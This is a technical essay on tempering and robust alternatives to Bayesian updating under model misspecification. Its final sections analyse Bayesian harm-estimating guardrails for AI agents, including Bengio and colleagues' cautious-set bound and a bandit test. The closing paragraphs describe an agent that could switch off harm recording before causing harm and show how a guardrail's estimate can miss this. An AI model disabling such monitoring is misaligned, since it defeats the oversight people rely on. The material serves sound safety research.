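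Underfitting is a broader explanation for several of these cases. If the standard posterior gives too much weight to hypotheses that fit the data poorly, making it sharper can improve both the fit and the forecasts. *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports an example outside neural networks, in which the untempered posterior clearly underfitted an expansion coefficient and a temperature of 0.24 gave better predictions. Underfitting explains why a lower temperature helps, but an analyst still has to find out whether the prior, the likelihood or the computation caused it.

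### Where the dispute stands

The large-sample theorem leaves the question open. McLatchie and colleagues see the same pattern in simple models, where forecasts improve as η rises and then level off, but they acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions. The theorem implies that $T=1$ and colder posteriors should forecast almost equally well once the posterior has concentrated, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found a large difference. A network with about as many weights as observations may have far too little data for its posterior to concentrate at $T=1$.

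Later experiments fit that reading. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian networks that learn to act by trial and error, so they begin with few observations. Colder posteriors performed better on a set of simple games, across five temperatures with 50 runs of each. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), by contrast, reduces the weight of the likelihood when sampling networks along a path between good solutions, because the ordinary posterior concentrates too much around the best-fitting network. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats both the prior and the inference method as possible causes of the advantage of colder posteriors, and cites evidence that this advantage depends on the network's design.

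Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute for large networks, so analysts often fit a simpler distribution that treats the weights as independent, called a mean-field approximation. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, study this approximation in networks with one hidden layer of $M$ units and no nonlinear functions. As $M$ grows with the data fixed, the penalty for differing from the prior outweighs the fit to the data, so in the limit the approximation does not depend on the data, even though the exact posterior does.

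A cold likelihood can offset this, but the forecast's mean and variance need different temperatures. The mean starts to respond to the data at temperatures of order $1/\sqrt M$, and the variance at order $1/M$. For a layer of $M = 10{,}000$ units, these are 1/100 and 1/10,000, apart from constants that depend on the data and the target. The temperature that gives the right variance makes the mean equal to the ordinary least-squares prediction, which the prior doesn't affect. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no temperature of the form $\tau/M^c$, with constants $\tau$ and $c$, gives both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior.

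In ordinary linear regression, the approximation gets the posterior mean right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that the approximation's forecasts are too uncertain for inputs that resemble the training data and too certain in other directions. A cold posterior can correct the excess variance without moving the mean, if the power applies to the prior too. A temperature below 1 can therefore bring an approximation closer to the standard posterior, so its success doesn't prove that the standard posterior was wrong.

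### Tuning the rate on held-out data

Many analysts would choose η by testing forecasts on held-out data, but this gains almost nothing once the posterior has concentrated. In the correct normal model with 100 observations, η = 1 beats the best-fitting single hypothesis by only 0.000025 units of log loss on average. The difference in loss typically varies by about 0.007 across held-out observations, so detecting an average this small would take hundreds of thousands of them. When McLatchie and colleagues chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation in small samples, they mostly got zero or infinity.

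When the model underestimates the noise, log loss favors a rate close to zero, as in the normal example. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated data with three covariates and fitted a regression that left one out. The model assumed a noise variance of 1, but the missing covariate raised the unexplained variance to 2. As the sample size $n$ rose from 100 to 1,000 to 5,000, the rate selected by Bayesian cross-validation fell roughly like $1/n$, so the effective sample size hardly grew.

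Such a low rate also distorts the estimates. In this regression, the prior pulls the coefficients toward zero by an amount of order $1/(\eta n)$, while their sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior mean behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples only if η falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. In the normal example with a $N(0,1)$ prior and η equal to $1/(3n)$, the posterior mean is a quarter of the sample mean at every sample size.

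The choice of score also matters. In the same simulations, cross-validation by squared error settled near a constant rate, as did SafeBayes. Squared error depends only on the center of the forecast, so in the normal example with a flat prior, the error is the same for every η. Classification accuracy is similarly limited because it ignores confidence. In a two-class problem, a forecast that gives every correct label 51% is as accurate as one that gives each 99%.

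The learning rate η that best predicts held-out data is therefore poor evidence of how much to trust the posterior over hypotheses. It may be near zero because the model underestimates the noise, or well above 1 because the prior is poor or the approximation does not use the data. Methods such as the one in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) target prediction directly, but an analyst can often correct the model instead. In the normal example, estimating the variance along with the mean raises the forecast probability of an observation above 3 from 0.14% to about 7%, while keeping η at 1.

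## What other repairs are there for a wrong likelihood?

Analysts often know that a model is wrong but can't write down a better one. Besides lowering the learning rate to a fixed value, they can cap the total weight of the data, score hypotheses by a different loss, or deliberately keep several hypotheses. These methods repair different failures.

### Coarsening

Bayes' rule conditions on the exact data. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, argue that this is a mistake if the data are slightly distorted. They suppose that some hypothesis in the model generated an idealized data set $X$, which nobody sees, and that the observed data $x$ have nearly the same distribution. The analyst should then condition only on what is known, which is that the two are close:

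$$\pi\big(\theta\mid d(X,x)<R\big).$$

Here $d$ measures the discrepancy between the two data sets and $R$ is the tolerance. The analyst rarely knows $R$ exactly, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. If $d$ is an estimate of the KL divergence, the coarsened posterior is approximately a generalized posterior with learning rate

$$\eta_n=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}.$$

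Roughly, the formula comes from adding two sources of uncertainty, one of order $1/n$ from random sampling and one of order $1/\alpha$ from the distortion. The total is what an analyst would have from $\alpha n/(\alpha+n)$ undistorted observations, so that number, $\eta_n n$, is the effective sample size. It never exceeds α. With α = 20, a hundred observations count as about 17 and a million count as just under 20. Miller and Dunson prove that the approximation is good when $n$ is much larger or much smaller than α.

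If the two coins have heads probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the true probability is 0.55, each toss adds 0.085 on average to the log odds for the 0.7 coin, so under standard Bayes the odds grow without limit. With α = 20, the log odds approach 20 × 0.085 = 1.7, and the odds settle near 5.4 to 1. After 10,000 tosses they typically lie between about 4.6 and 6.4 to 1, and the fluctuations keep shrinking. If the true probability is 0.5, the odds settle at 1 to 1 instead of swinging between the two coins as they do under standard Bayes.

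Setting α = 20 gives the exponential tolerance a mean of 0.05, which equals the KL divergence from the truth to the better coin.

### Choosing α

An analyst who can guess the size of the distortion can set α in this way. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a coin is fair, and thinks recording errors could shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02. Near one half, a shift of ε corresponds to a KL divergence of about $2\varepsilon^2$, which gives $\alpha=1/(2\varepsilon^2)=1250$. Miller and Dunson compare the fair coin with an alternative that spreads its prior evenly over all heads probabilities, and give the two equal prior probability. If 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, standard Bayes eventually rejects the fair coin with near certainty. By their formula, the coarsened posterior probability of the fair coin is about 96% however many tosses there are. With 56% heads, a much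 larger shift than the experimenter expected, it falls to about 0.3%.

Without such a guess, the analyst can plot a calibration curve, which shows how well the posterior fits the data and how complex its hypotheses are at each α. Complexity might be the number of clusters, for example. Often the fit improves quickly at first and then levels off while complexity keeps growing, and the analyst picks the α at the corner. For a million tosses with 51% heads, the corner was at about 2,500, and values from 1,200 to 4,000 gave similar results. The method needs a measure of complexity, so it doesn't work for two equally simple coins.

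Miller and Dunson also suggest trying a range of values for α, or estimating the discrepancy directly where practical. As a rule of thumb, α should be the number of observations needed to notice the distortion.

### Where coarsening works, and what it costs

Coarsening is most useful when standard Bayes adds complexity to compensate for small defects in the model. Flow cytometers measure several properties of tens of thousands of blood cells, and biologists group the cells into populations, traditionally by drawing boundaries by hand. A common model treats each population as a normal distribution, but real populations have other shapes, so the standard posterior uses several normal distributions for each one. In one sample of 23,377 cells, an expert found three populations, while the standard posterior typically had 13 sizable clusters.

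Miller and Dunson chose α = 200 because it gave the best agreement with expert labels on six training samples. For the sample of 23,377 cells, this means a learning rate of about 0.008. They then tested α = 200 on six other samples, using a measure of agreement for which 1 is perfect. The standard posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62. The coarsened posterior scored at least 0.87 on five samples and 0.67 on the sixth. Raising α to 500 would have given 0.94 on that sixth sample. These results come from a fast algorithm that only approximates the tempered posterior, and the choice of α relied on labels that many analysts wouldn't have.

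The main drawback is that uncertainty never disappears, even if the model is correct. If the true probability of heads is exactly 0.7, the coarsened odds in the two-coin example with α = 20 stop at about 880 to 1. Miller and Dunson (2015), in an earlier version of *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a regression example in which the true relationship is slightly curved but the model assumes a straight line. With 10,000 observations, the standard 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values. The coarsened intervals contained all six true values, but at least one interval was much wider than necessary. This result depended on choosing α from the known size of the curvature.

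The normal example shows how wide the intervals can get. The KL divergence from $N(\theta^*,4)$ to $N(\theta^*,1)$ is about 0.81, so the matching α is about 1.2. With 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is then 0.9, although the sample mean typically misses $\theta^*$ by only 0.2. The extra width makes sense if the distortion might have moved the mean, but a calibrated rate of 1/4 is much better if it only added noise. Miller and Dunson leave a coverage guarantee for future work. Coarsening also rules out updating in batches, because the learning rate depends on the total number of observations.

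### A loss aimed at the quantity of interest

If the best-in-class hypothesis is wrong about the quantity the analyst wants, a more direct repair is to drop the likelihood and use a loss that this quantity minimizes. Wu and Martin tested this on a medical problem. Doctors measure how much a patient improves, for instance by the drop in blood pressure, and ask whether the patient feels that the treatment worked. They want the threshold θ at which improvements start to matter to patients. If $X$ is the measured improvement and $Y$ is +1 for patients who feel better and −1 for the rest, the threshold is the cutoff that misclassifies the fewest patients:

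$$\theta^\dagger=\arg\min_\theta P\{Y\ne\operatorname{sign}(X-\theta)\}.$$

An analyst could fit a logistic regression and take the point where the fitted curve crosses one half. This model assumes that the probability of feeling better rises along a single S-shaped curve. In the simulations, the real curve was a blend of two S-shapes, with 70% of the weight on one centered at 5 and 30% on another centered at 7, 8 or 9. When the second center is at 9, the real curve rises to 0.7, levels off and then rises again. The logistic curve can't follow this shape, so it crosses one half in the wrong place.

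Wu and Martin applied SafeBayes and the three other selection rules from their regression study to the logistic model. With the second center at 9, coverage of the 95% intervals was 73% to 75% with 100 patients and 23% to 29% with 400. Coverage fell with more data because the intervals shrank around the wrong threshold. With 400 patients, the typical error was about 0.5, but the average interval extended less than 0.4 to either side.

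Even the calibration algorithm, which targets coverage, failed, because it adjusts the intervals until they contain the fitted model's threshold often enough, and that threshold is wrong. The experiment tested only four selection rules, so it does not show that every learning rate would fail. A low enough rate would make the intervals wide enough to reach the true threshold. But the fitted threshold's error does not shrink with more data, so the rate would have to fall in proportion to $1/n$, as it does in coarsening.

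The Gibbs posterior gives each misclassified patient a loss of 1 and every other patient a loss of 0. It needs no model of how the probability of feeling better depends on the improvement. With 400 patients, the results over 500 simulated data sets were as follows:

| Center of the second S-shape | Logistic model, calibrated η: coverage (average length) | Gibbs posterior, calibrated η | Gibbs posterior, SafeBayes |
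|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91% (0.42) | 95% (0.97) | 59% (0.38) |
| 8 | 62% (0.54) | 97% (1.40) | 59% (0.49) |
| 9 | 24% (0.69) | 96% (1.95) | 62% (0.54) |

Across all sample sizes, the calibrated Gibbs posterior had coverage between 93% and 97%. Changing the loss was not enough on its own, since SafeBayes covered the true threshold only 59% to 83% of the time. Its learning rates were close to 1, whereas the calibrated rates were between 0.23 and 0.50 and fell as the sample grew. As in the normal example, the SafeBayes score favors a narrow posterior. Coverage gets worse with more data because the error of a threshold estimated from a 0-or-1 loss typically shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so a posterior with a fixed rate becomes too narrow.

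The calibrated Gibbs posterior achieves correct coverage but is less precise. When the second center was at 7, the logistic model was only mildly wrong, and its intervals were less than half as long as the calibrated Gibbs intervals while still covering 91% of the time. When the second center was at 9, the calibrated Gibbs posterior had more than twice the mean squared error of the SafeBayes version at 400 patients. A posterior over cutoffs also does not give the probability that a particular patient will feel better.

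### Losses that limit the pull of outliers

Sometimes the analyst still wants the model's parameter, but a few bad observations distort its estimate. A uniform power does not help much, because it discounts good and bad observations equally. In the sensor example, where 1% of the readings are faulty values of 100, a posterior for $N(\theta,1)$ with a flat prior is centered near 1 at any η. With 10,000 readings, η would have to fall to 0.0004 to put 0 within two posterior standard deviations of the center, and the posterior would then be as wide as one based on four readings.

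The density-power loss, or β-loss, discounts an observation more if the hypothesis made it unlikely. Lee and colleagues give it, for one observation, as

$$\ell_\beta(\theta,x)=-\frac{1}{\beta-1}\,p_\theta(x)^{\beta-1}+\frac1\beta\int p_\theta(z)^\beta\,dz .$$

As β approaches 1, this becomes log loss, apart from a constant. When β is greater than 1, the first term stays bounded as $p_\theta(x)$ approaches zero, so one reading that looks impossible under a hypothesis cannot rule it out. The integral keeps the loss from favoring hypotheses just because they are very concentrated. For the model $N(\theta,1)$, the integral does not depend on θ.

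In the derivative of the first term, each observation's ordinary pull on the estimate is multiplied by $p_\theta(x)^{\beta-1}$. For $N(\theta,1)$ and β = 1.5, this factor is 78% of its peak value when the observation is one unit from θ, 11% at three units, and 0.2% at five. The faulty readings at 100 therefore have practically no pull on a mean near 0, so the posterior is centered near 0 and still uses the other 9,900 readings.

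*Robust Bayesian Regression with Synthetic Posterior Distributions* tests posteriors based on a related robust divergence on contaminated regression data. The table gives the average KL divergence over 300 simulated data sets, for which smaller is better:

| Contamination | Standard linear model | Linear model with t-distributed errors | Robust posterior, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.69 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
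| 10% | 2.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 15% | 2.89 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

In *Robust Bayesian Regression with Synthetic Posterior Distributions*, the robust posterior cut the divergence by almost 90% at every level of contamination. But an ordinary Bayesian model with heavier tails achieved most of that improvement. At 5% contamination, it also did better than the second version of the robust posterior, which scored 0.32. An analyst who knows that outliers are the problem may therefore not need a new loss function.

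Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use a different loss that also discounts outliers. It compares the slopes of the model's log density and the true one, and gives less weight to observations far from a chosen center. The weight on an observation $y$ is proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where γ and $c$ can be the mean and standard deviation of the current forecast. In one experiment, the analyst chooses where to take measurements in order to find two signal sources, and some measurements are corrupted. The standard Bayesian method failed to find both sources, whereas the robust method found them. Here the loss affects the choice of measurements as well as the conclusions drawn from them.

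Robust losses waste some information when the data are clean. For a correct normal model and β = 1.5, the variance of the estimated mean is about 19% higher than under log loss. The analyst still has to choose η. In this example, η must be about 2.4 to give intervals with the stated coverage, and that value changes with the units of measurement. Recording lengths in centimeters instead of meters divides the β-loss by 10 when β = 1.5, so η has to be ten times larger to give the same posterior. Lee and colleagues choose η and β together using held-out data.

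A more serious problem is that rare observations are not always errors. If the sensor readings of 100 were real, a robust loss would discount them just as strongly, and the analyst would lose the only evidence of extreme events.

### Posteriors that keep a mixture

The repairs so far aim at a single parameter value, even if coarsening never becomes certain of it. If no single hypothesis forecasts well, the analyst may want a posterior that remains spread out. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* replaces the average loss of the individual hypotheses with the loss of their averaged forecast. With log loss, the posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimizes

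$$\sum_{i=1}^n-\log\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p_\theta(x_i)\big]+\frac1\lambda D(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where λ controls how much the data count relative to the prior. The Gibbs posterior minimizes the same expression with the logarithm inside the average. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the change does:

$$q(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\left\{\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_q(x_i)}\right\},\qquad p_q(x)=\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim q}[p_\theta(x)].$$

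A hypothesis gains weight by assigning high probability to observations that the current mixture predicts badly. A hypothesis that predicts poorly overall can therefore keep its weight if it does well on observations that the others predict badly.

When the true probability is 0.55, the best mixture of the two coins puts 62.5% of the weight on the 0.7 coin. At these weights, the average of $p_\theta(x)/p_q(x)$ is 1 for both coins, so further tosses don't shift the weight toward either coin on average. The posterior approaches this mixture as data accumulate, whereas Bayes' rule eventually puts nearly all the weight on the 0.7 coin.

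In the normal example, the best mixture spreads θ around $\theta^*$ with variance 3. Adding the model's own variance of 1 gives forecasts with the true variance of 4, and the probability of an observation above $\theta^*+3$ is the correct 6.7%. But the method can only add variance. If the true variance is 0.25, the best mixture puts all the weight on $\theta^*$, and its forecast is still too wide.

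This method repairs forecasts but makes the posterior less useful for other purposes. In the normal example, θ has a standard deviation of 1.7 at every large sample size, so its spread does not measure how accurately the data determine the mean. A weight of 62.5% on a coin also does not represent a 62.5% belief that the coin is the right one. In the example with infinitely many clues, the method would favor the mixture of bad hypotheses that SafeBayes is designed to avoid.

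It is also hard to compute, because $q$ appears on both sides of the equation. McLatchie and Sharrock (2026) explain in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* that the main method with theoretical guarantees has been to move a large collection of hypotheses gradually toward the solution. They derive an approximation whose density can be evaluated directly, so analysts can use standard sampling methods.

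### Sets of priors and likelihoods

An analyst can compute a posterior for each prior or likelihood in a set and report the range of answers. This approach, called classical robust Bayes, shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions the analyst can't defend. According to Miller and Dunson, most of this work has concerned the choice of prior, including rules that minimize the worst expected loss over a set of priors.

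Using a set of priors does little to correct a wrong likelihood. If 50 tosses give 20 heads and 30 tails, the likelihood favors the 0.3 coin over the 0.7 coin by about 4,800 to 1. When the prior probability of the 0.3 coin ranges from 5% to 50%, its posterior probability ranges only from 99.6% to 99.98%. The range is narrow, but every value in it is wrong if the true probability of heads is 0.55, which makes the 0.7 coin the better hypothesis.

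Now suppose the analyst starts from equal prior weights and allows each coin's heads probability to be off by up to 0.15. The first coin's probability can be from 0.55 to 0.85, and the second coin's from 0.15 to 0.45. This set contains the truth, but the posterior probability of the second coin now ranges from about 0.1% to almost 100%. More tosses do not narrow the range, because the set always contains some pairs that favor the first coin and others that favor the second. To learn anything, the analyst has to discard likelihoods that fit badly. Comparing how well the two coins fit, each at its best-fitting value, would eventually identify the first coin.

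The analyst can also apply the set to forecasts. Miller and Dunson cite a 2001 proposal by Hansen and Sargent to minimize the worst expected loss over all distributions near an estimated one. If the estimated distribution gives an event probability $p$, the highest probability $q$ among distributions within KL divergence $r$ of it solves

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=r .$$

In the normal example with η = 1, setting $r=0.05$ raises the highest probability of an observation above $\theta^*+3$ from 0.14% to about 2.5%. For the set to contain the true distribution, $r$ has to be about 0.8, which raises the highest probability to about 20%, three times the true value. The range is this wide because the set includes every distortion of that size, even those that put all the extra probability on this event.

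## Does down-weighting the likelihood make a harm estimator suitably cautious?

A guardrail that averages over hypotheses can miss a danger that only a few of them predict. It can instead use the highest harm probability among the hypotheses with enough posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that this maximum rarely falls below the true harm probability if one of the hypotheses is true. A lower learning rate extends part of the result to a misspecified model class but can also make a harm estimate less cautious.

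### The harm bound

The theorem covers a finite or countable set of hypotheses and allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, largest first. The cautious set contains every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it:

$$\mathcal C_\alpha=\Big\{\theta_n:\ \pi(\theta_n\mid x_{1:t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}\pi(\theta_m\mid x_{1:t})\Big\}.$$

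If four hypotheses have weights of 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, a threshold of α = 0.01 excludes only the last one, and α = 0.1 excludes all but the first. Any hypothesis with a weight of at least α belongs to the set, because the weights never sum to more than 1. The set is finite even if the class of hypotheses is infinite. With α = 0.01 and a top weight of 10%, it has at most 230 members.

Let $\theta^*$ be the true hypothesis, $a$ a proposed action in its context, and $H$ the event that harm occurs. If $\alpha<\delta\,\pi(\theta^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every time and for every action:

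$$P(H\mid\theta^*,a,x_{1:t})\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in\mathcal C_\alpha}P(H\mid\theta,a,x_{1:t}).$$

For a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 10% and a failure probability δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.005.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, $1/\pi(\theta^*\mid x_{1:t})$. Each observation multiplies a rival's odds against the true hypothesis by the likelihood ratio $p_\theta/p_{\theta^*}$. This ratio averages at most 1 under the true distribution, because weighting by $p_{\theta^*}$ cancels the denominator. The reciprocal therefore does not rise on average, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never does, the true hypothesis's posterior weight stays above δ times its prior weight. That bound exceeds α, so the true hypothesis is always in the cautious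 set, and the maximum harm probability over the set is at least the true harm probability.

Bengio and colleagues also prove two simpler bounds. For independent observations, a guardrail can use the harm probability of the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data, this is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. For dependent observations, the largest product divided by $\delta\,\pi(\theta^*)$ is an upper bound, but it is often too high to be useful. With the numbers above, a hypothesis with 1% of the weight and a 50% harm probability already raises it to 100%.

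All three results require the true hypothesis to have positive prior weight. To choose α for the cautious set, an analyst also needs a lower limit on that weight.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There were 10 actions, each with 10 visible yes-or-no features. An action's average reward was the number of features it had that were on a hidden list, and each reward included normal noise with variance 1. The hypotheses were the 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start.

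The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the average reward they expected from the best action. The most attractive actions were therefore the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail rejected any action whose harm probability exceeded a threshold. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected every action. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied the threshold.

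For comparison, one guardrail was given the true hypothesis. It allowed almost no explosions at strict rejection thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is about 93%, so even with a perfect harm estimate, the threshold needs to account for repeated risks. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior allowed no explosions at strict thresholds but many at looser ones, and it generally earned less than the guardrail given the true hypothesis.

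Results for the cautious set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action even at loose thresholds, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The bandit experiment does not show that taking a maximum gives a better compromise than averaging with a stricter threshold.

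In a separate test without rejections or explosions, the agent chose actions uniformly at random. Each hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gave a guarantee only for α below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the maximum still exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

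The true list was always among the hypotheses, so the experiment does not show what happens under misspecification.

### The bound with a tempered posterior

The proof fails when no hypothesis is true, because the likelihood ratios can then average more than 1. For example, the hypotheses could again be the 0.7 and 0.3 coins while the true probability of heads is 0.55. With equal priors and α = 0.01, standard Bayes drops the 0.7 coin, the better of the two, from the cautious set once there are six more tails than heads, which happens in about 30% of sequences. If the 0.7 coin were true, the theorem would limit the probability of dropping it to about 2%.

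Tempering can restore the argument. The following extension is an original derivation that combines Bengio and colleagues' proof with the central condition, not a theorem from their paper. Let $\theta^*$ now be the best-in-class hypothesis, with positive prior weight, and let $R_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})$ be the ratio of the probabilities that θ and $\theta^*$ give to the next observation. Assume that the central condition holds at every step, whatever the earlier observations were:

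$$\mathbf E^*\big[R_\theta(X_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})^\eta\,\big|\,x_{1:t}\big]\le1\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

The quantity to follow is

$$M_t(\eta)=\sum_\theta\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^tR_\theta(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})^\eta=\frac{\pi(\theta^*)}{\pi_\eta(\theta^*\mid x_{1:t})}.$$

The ratio of the prior weight of the best-in-class hypothesis $\theta^*$ to its tempered posterior weight starts at 1 and, under the central condition, does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\theta^*$ always keeps more than $\delta$ times its prior weight. If $\alpha<\delta\,\pi(\theta^*)$, then with the same probability $\theta^*$ stays in the cautious set of the tempered posterior, and the highest harm probability in that set is at least the one $\theta^*$ assigns.

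At the critical rate for the two coins, about 0.24, α = 0.01 excludes the better coin only when tails lead by 23, which happens in about 1% of sequences.

Published methods for related problems rely on the same condition. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) uses it for inference about the parameter with the smallest expected loss. *Multiple Testing in Generalized Universal Inference* (2024) says that these methods are valid in finite samples if the learning rate is small enough, and that the condition is not particularly restrictive in most applications.

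The condition may be more restrictive for a guardrail that watches an agent over time. By Jensen's inequality, it implies that $\theta^*$ has the lowest expected log loss at every step, not just on average. Suppose one hypothesis predicts an agent's coding best and another predicts its web browsing best. The best hypothesis then changes whenever the agent switches between these tasks, so no positive η satisfies the condition at every step.

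A weaker guarantee still applies over a limited period if the condition nearly holds. If the tempered ratios average at most $e^\epsilon$ at each step, the failure probability over $T$ steps is at most $\delta e^{\epsilon T}$. For the two coins and a true probability of 0.5, the critical rate is zero, but over 1,000 tosses at η = 0.03, the bound on the failure probability rises only from 5% to about 7%.

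The larger difference from the original bound is that the tempered one covers only the harm probability under $\theta^*$, not the true harm probability. $\theta^*$ is the hypothesis that best predicts the observations, but the observations may reveal little about harm. If $\theta^*$ understates the harm probability by at most γ, the true probability is at most the maximum over the cautious set plus γ. In the normal example, γ must be more than six percentage points if harm means an observation above $\theta^*+3$. Neither the proof nor the choice of η limits γ.

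### Trading the learning rate against the threshold

Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors, and the log likelihood of one is Δ lower than that of the other. The weaker hypothesis stays in the cautious set as long as

$$\eta\,\Delta\le\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.01, a hypothesis is kept if its log-likelihood deficit is at most 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) at η = 1, which is standard Bayes, or 46 nats at η = 0.1. Keeping a hypothesis with a 46-nat deficit under standard Bayes would require an α of about $10^{-20}$.

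With equal priors, lowering η and lowering α therefore have the same effect on the set. The effects differ when the priors are unequal. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and fits the data as well as its rival. It belongs to the set at η = 1 and α = $10^{-20}$, but not at η = 0.1 and α = 0.01. A very low α lets in hypotheses that were implausible from the start, and in a large class some of these will predict harm from almost any action. An analyst who distrusts the likelihood more than the prior has a reason to lower η rather than α.

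A lower η also permits a higher α for the same failure probability. Let $\bar\eta$ be the largest rate at which the central condition holds at every step. By Jensen's inequality, for any smaller rate η,

$$M_t(\eta)\le M_t(\bar\eta)^{\eta/\bar\eta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best-in-class hypothesis therefore always keeps more than $\delta^{\eta/\bar\eta}$ times its prior weight. If that prior weight is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ can be up to 0.005 at the critical rate ($\eta = \bar\eta$) and up to about 0.047 at a quarter of that rate.

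The drawback of down-weighting is that bad hypotheses stay in the cautious set longer. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts harm from every useful action, starts with the same prior weight as its rival, and loses 0.1 nats to it per observation on average. With α = 0.01, it typically leaves the cautious set after about 46 observations at η = 1, and after about 460 at η = 0.1. Until then, the guardrail blocks every useful action. With coarsening, the false hypothesis could stay permanently, because if the data never count for more than 20 observations, its deficit levels off at about 2 nats.

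Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit even a very large data set while predicting harm from harmless actions. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. The demonstrations would provide evidence against such hypotheses, but a lower η would reduce the weight of that evidence too.

### When a lower rate does not add caution

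If every hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of 1% or less, then any average or maximum of those probabilities is also 1% or less, at any η. A guardrail with a 2% threshold would therefore allow the action even if its true harm probability were 50%. To change this, an analyst would have to add hypotheses or widen the forecasts of the existing ones.

When the hypotheses do disagree about harm, tempering can lower the average harm probability. Suppose one hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.1 and gives a harm probability of 0.5, while the other has a prior weight of 0.9 and gives 0.001. If the data are 100 times as likely under the first, standard Bayes raises its weight to 92%, and the average harm probability is 0.46. At η = 0.2, the likelihood ratio shrinks to 2.5, so the weight rises only to 22% and the average is 0.11. A guardrail with a 20% threshold would reject the action under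 standard Bayes but accept it at η = 0.2.

The effect goes the other way when the data favor the safe hypothesis. With equal priors and data that favor safety by 100 to 1, the average rises from 0.6% at η = 1 to 14% at η = 0.2. The general rule comes from differentiating the average with respect to η. With $h(\theta)$ for the harm probability under θ and $L(\theta)$ for its likelihood,

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbf E_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}[h(\theta)]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}\big(h(\theta),\log L(\theta)\big).$$

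Lowering η reduces the influence of the data, including any evidence of danger. It therefore raises the harm estimate if the safer hypotheses tend to fit better, and lowers it if the more dangerous ones do.

The cautious set can lose a dangerous hypothesis in the same way. If the hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.5% and the data favor it by 100 to 1, its posterior weight is 33% at η = 1 but 0.8% at η = 0.1. With α = 0.01, the hypothesis drops out of the set at η = 0.1, and the highest harm probability in the set falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The tempered bound does not prevent this, because it requires the best-in-class hypothesis to have a prior weight well above α.

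A guardrail can avoid losing such warnings by computing the cautious set at both η = 1 and a lower rate, and taking the highest harm probability across both sets. The tempered guarantee still holds, since adding hypotheses can only raise the maximum. But the guardrail will also reject more harmless actions.

No learning rate can separate hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two hypotheses that differ only in whether the harm signal shows that harm occurred or that the system recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both give every observation the same probability. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and so is any power of it, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value however much data arrives.

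Suppose an agent could switch off the recording and then cause harm. The "occurred" hypothesis gives this action a 90% probability of harm, and the "recorded" hypothesis gives it zero. If their prior weights are equal, the average is 45% at every η. If the prior favors "recorded" by 1,000 to 1, the average is about 0.09% at every η, and a cautious set with α = 0.01 contains only the "recorded" hypothesis.

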